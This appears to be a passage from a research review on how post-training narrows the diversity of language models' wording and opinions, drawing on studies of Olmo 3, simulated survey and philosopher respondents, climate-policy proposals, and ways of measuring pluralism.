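Here $q_k$ is the share of survey respondents who hold opinion $k$, and $D$ is the share of replies that would have to change for the model to match the survey. If 90% of respondents favour the current limits, $D$ is 0% for the first model and 80% for the second.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares the spread of simulated respondents' answers with that of human answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average 24% of the human figure, or 23% with a faster sampling method. On eight questions, seven of them about ethical norms, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer.

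A model can vary its wording a great deal while expressing one opinion. "Leave the limits where they are", "Today's rules strike a sensible balance" and "I see no reason to slow drivers down" share almost no words, but all three support the current speed limits, so the entropy of their opinions is 0. "I would keep the current limit" and "I would lower the current limit" disagree, though they differ by only one word. Measuring diversity by counting distinct words would therefore give the three sentences that agree a higher score than the two that disagree.

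Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. In one line of these models, a score for varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

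### What models from different companies have in common

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for slogans, explanations and hypothetical scenarios, and tested 25 models on 100 of them. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a set of phone cases. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, although both were Qwen models from the same company.

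This weakens the case for a panel of debaters from different companies, which is meant to include views that one company's model would miss. If the models tend to produce the same few ideas, most debates will start with those ideas, much as correlated errors can leave a panel with no correct answer to find. The researchers warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when the models' training overlaps.

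The similarity scores exaggerate how alike the models' answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so a similarity of 0.75 between two companies' models is not much higher than the typical score for two different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the exaggeration does not account for all of the similarity.

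Sorting answers by content shows more clearly how alike they are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Three answers drawn at random from this group would all do so about 62% of the time. But answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, one cannot tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

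Few of these requests involve a contested question, and two models that write the same advertisement could still give different opinions on speed limits. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models produce a wider range of ideas than older ones, though still a narrower range than a web search.

Combining models from different companies can make a group's ideas more diverse, depending on how the models interact. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares groups that generated ideas using one model with groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing the models raised the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some members had more authority than others, but lowered it by 4% in groups of equals. The researchers suggest that models with different training are less likely to defer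 politely to a leader, and that groups of equals were already exploring widely. They tested only these three models, and each model kept the same role throughout.

### Evidence that later training narrows opinions

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then use fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. If this later training is what narrows the range of opinions models express, a developer who trains on debates could reduce the narrowing by changing the method or the data. Such changes would help less if the base model already strongly favours a few answers.

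In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared book reviews by people and models. They took ten human reviews of each of 742 books, had models write up to ten more, and scored each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average score was above 0.95 for 2.8% of the books when people wrote the reviews and for 5.9% when Llama 2, a base model, wrote them. The share was 44.7% with Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1% with Llama-2-chat, a version trained on human preferences. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as particular people reduced its share to 58.1%.

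Wu and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences harms diversity the most. The large difference between the base model and both assistants supports the idea that later training matters. But the two assistants, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, were trained separately, so the difference between them could come from the data as well as the method.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured differences between simulated people separately from variation in each person's own answers. Suppose half of a group's answers to "what colour is chalk?" are white and half are blue. Half the members might always think of white and the rest of blue, or every member might waver between the two. Only the first group contains people with different views. The researchers asked each simulated person twice and compared the distance between one person's two answers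 with the distance between different people's answers. If these distances are 10 and 30 units, the diversity score is $(30-10)/\sqrt{2}\approx 14$. If both are 30, the score is 0. Real people scored 15.8 on average.

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares five pairs of models on this colour test and another about which of two animals or politicians is more similar to a third. Only one model in each pair was trained on preferences. The preference-trained models generally had similar or lower diversity, except in one Gemma comparison on colours. No model reached the human score on colours. Placing unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased diversity more than describing a person for the model to imitate.

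After consensus training, a model might support lower speed limits in half its replies. Its answers would look diverse when measured by entropy, but the model may have no stable set of reasons for either position.

Karouzos and colleagues could track diversity from one training stage to the next because Olmo 3 comes in several lines built on the same base model. The "Think" line learned to reason from about 2.3 million texts written by two teacher models. The "Instruct" line learned from more varied sources. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. The table shows changes in diversity of meaning as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

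| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little diversity in the Think line, which had already lost most of it, and much more in the Instruct line. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the diversity that model had lost, so varied training text seems able to reverse part of the loss. RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because its stories were no better than the base model's. It may have stayed diverse on many tasks because training barely changed it there.

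Reward models, which score text during preference training, are another possible cause. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and reward models matched those ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Training would then favour some of these answers over others that people consider about as good.

### Evidence that the base model was already narrow

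Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that later training mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They gave 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, most requests already produced answers with an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised the similarity only slightly.

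Fine-tuning could still have caused that similarity, so they next controlled the training data. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. The model still had favourite comparisons for most topics, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the data:

- If it used the model's favourite comparison, 48% to 92% of the model's answers on that topic then used it.
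- If it used the sixth most common comparison, 1% to 12% did.
- If it compared the topic to food, which the model had never done, the comparison did not catch on.

Base models' answers could also become more alike without further training. The models produced varied metaphors when given a plain request. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. A debate between Llama and Olmo would therefore probably have started with two metaphors, rather than the one likely in a debate between two copies of either model.

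Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. In their own data, this holds only for rare examples. The model learned a food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times, which was still less than 1% of the training set. A developer who trained on thousands of majority labels would repeat the majority's opinion far more often than that.

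These results are compatible with those of Wu, Murthy and Karouzos. A base model has favourite answers, but it still gives others when the prompt doesn't resemble a conversation with an assistant. Later training makes the assistant's narrower range of answers the default, and the training data and method affect how narrow that range becomes. Training can also change which answers are favourites, as it did for some topics between the base version of Llama 3.1 and Meta's own assistant. Fortier and colleagues tested mainly metaphors, so it is uncertain whether base models have equally strong favourites among political or moral opinions.

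### Counting only the good answers

Some of a base model's variety comes from answers that nobody would want. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-trained models could do better than base models when judged on quality as well as diversity. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 80 different plots, but only 20 of the stories are readable, each with its own plot. A preference-trained model might write 95 readable stories with 35 different plots. It would have fewer plots overall, but 15 more among the readable stories.

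Karouzos and colleagues made a similar correction on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Lost diversity among correct answers made up 38% of the total loss on short programming problems, so most of the loss there came from having fewer distinct wrong answers. The share was 83% on instructions with strict requirements, such as a fixed format.

Contested questions have no agreed answers that could be used to separate errors from minority views. A judge could rate how well a reply argues its case, but judges may give higher ratings to opinions they share. The finding that preference training improves useful diversity is therefore only weak evidence that models' opinions stay diverse.

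### Which proposals disappear

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) comes closest to measuring how later training changes what models say about policy. The researchers asked base models and assistants from eight families for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change. They used 64 versions of the question and collected 50 answers to each. Another model extracted the proposals, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics. They estimated how later training changed the frequency of each topic across the eight families.

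Assistants mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models did, and were less likely to mention nuclear power, social and political change, or alternative economic systems. In a smaller test on poverty and homelessness, large assistants favoured universal basic income and retraining for new jobs, and neglected landlord and pension reform. Models from different developers shifted in the same direction, which is better evidence that models are becoming more alike than a high similarity score would be.

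Peter and colleagues' statistical model estimates that a large assistant's odds of mentioning renewable energy are about 45 times those of a small base model. However, they present this headline figure misleadingly, writing that the assistant is about 45 times more likely to mention it. If the base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the assistant would do so in about 83%, or roughly eight times as often.

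The questions also asked for a single best solution, often in one sentence. An assistant that leaves out other proposals may just be following instructions better than a base model. Asking for several proposals would show whether it has lost the others or ranks them lower. Some of the missing topics returned when four low-cost commercial models were told to brainstorm before answering, but social and political change remained rare. The same four models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open assistants did, so a topic that is rare in some assistants' answers need not stay rare. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, had the range of proposals closest to the base models'. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models, but one such model is weak evidence.

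### Philosophers and their simulations

Models that replace people in a debate or survey need to disagree as people do. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether models do this, using the views that 277 professional philosophers had posted online on 100 questions. They gave each model a philosopher's profile, including specialisms and place of study, and asked it to answer as that philosopher. They tested six models and a fine-tuned version of one of them.

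The philosophers' answers to a question, scored from 0 (rejecting a position) to 1 (accepting it), had an average variance of 0.062. The models' answers had variances of 0.026 to 0.043, or 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. Shi and Haupt report a larger gap of 1.8 to 3.6 times on the project's web page, apparently because they coded some answers differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on ten questions.

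The models also exaggerated how closely philosophers' views follow their specialisms. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among simulated philosophers, the difference averaged 69 points. Some strong associations in the models' answers were accurate, such as the one between specialising in philosophy of religion and believing in God.

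The philosophers' views also followed less regular patterns than the models' answers. Shi and Haupt looked for underlying dimensions of disagreement, like the left-right scale in politics. The six most important dimensions explained 22% of the variation among philosophers and 28% to 34% among the models' simulations of them. The main dimension among philosophers combined questions from logic, metaphysics and philosophy of mind, while the main dimension in GPT-4o's answers consisted mostly of questions about consciousness and the mind.

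Some of this loss occurs because the researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most likely answer for each profile. If 70% of a field's specialists accept a view and their profiles offer no other clue, the best guess is that any given specialist accepts it. A model that guesses this way will be right about most individuals, but its simulated specialists will all agree. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities might restore some of the disagreement, which Shi and Haupt leave for future work. In the human data, 81% of the possible answers are also missing because philosophers chose which questions to answer.

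In the result most relevant to debate training, Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 3,434 answers from philosophers, preferring each philosopher's real position to its opposite. The links between the model's answers to different questions became more realistic, but the answers also became more uniform, even though the training data contained disagreement. The average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions on which all simulated philosophers agreed rose from 7 to 15. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned which position was usually preferred instead of how positions vary, though they also mention overfitting and the small amount of data.

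### When agreement is a gain

When a question has a right answer, training is meant to make models converge on it. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's solutions to programming problems were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and ran faster. Its correct solutions also used a narrower range of algorithms than correct human solutions. That is an acceptable trade-off for working code, but Wu and colleagues warn that one security flaw could then recur in many companies' software.

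Users who are brainstorming or writing fiction usually want variety, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out, but more variety is not always better on contested questions. Peter and colleagues note that a model with the widest possible range of views would also repeat harmful ones, and that someone has to decide which views are valuable. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) therefore argues that, before measuring diversity, researchers should let the people affected specify which differences matter.

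Pluralism, the aim that a model can represent several reasonable views, can mean three things. Suppose 60% of people want to keep the current speed limits, 30% want lower limits in towns, and 10% want lower limits everywhere.

| Aim | What the model should do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Show several views | Explain all three views in one reply | It leaves out the view held by 10% |
| Match a population | Express the views in 60%, 30% and 10% of its replies | It supports the current limits in 90% of replies |
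| Adopt a requested view | Argue well for whichever view the user asks for | It argues well only for the current limits |

A model meant to show several views could give every user the same balanced reply. Its average similarity would be 1 and its entropy 0, the worst possible scores for diversity, even though every user would see all of those views. A model that matched the population exactly would score well on all measures, but one user in ten would see only the case for lower limits everywhere. Matching the population is more useful for simulating a survey than for advising a person.

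Training on majority labels makes it harder for a model to match the distribution of opinions in a population. Consensus statements that record disagreement could help a model present several views, and debates with assigned sides could help it adopt a view that a user requests. But a model that can argue for any view on request may still give the same opinion to everyone who does not ask for a different one.

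Asking models for variety also has a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues requested metaphors with prompts meant to avoid obvious answers, such as telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

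### What nobody has measured directly

None of the studies described so far compares the range of a model's opinions before and after consensus or debate training. Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity while training models on debates, but they used questions with right answers. The claim that training on majority labels would remove minority opinions from a model is therefore an inference from how the training methods work and their effects in mathematics.

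The closest measurement on contested questions was made on the Think line of Olmo 3. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, its replies were 78% less diverse in meaning than the base model's. However, the text it was trained on from two teacher models consisted of ordinary reasoning examples rather than debates or consensus statements. Many of the replies still contradicted one another, so the model may have kept different opinions while its replies became more alike in other ways. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

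The idea that training on a shared consensus would make different companies' models more alike is also an inference. Peter and colleagues found a common shift after ordinary assistant training, and sharing labels would add another common influence. But models can narrow in different directions, as Llama's river and Olmo's thief show, and no experiment has separated the effect of shared labels from that of similar pretraining.

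A direct test would ask a model the same contested questions before and after training on majority labels, consensus statements or whole debates. People would sort the replies by opinion, so that a change in wording would not be counted as a change in view. Researchers would also ask the model to list the main views and argue for each one, which would show whether it could still express a missing opinion or had lost it altogether. To detect a fall in a minority opinion from 10% to 5% of replies, they would need roughly 430 replies per question from each version of the model. Testing two or more model families would show whether their opinions had moved closer together.
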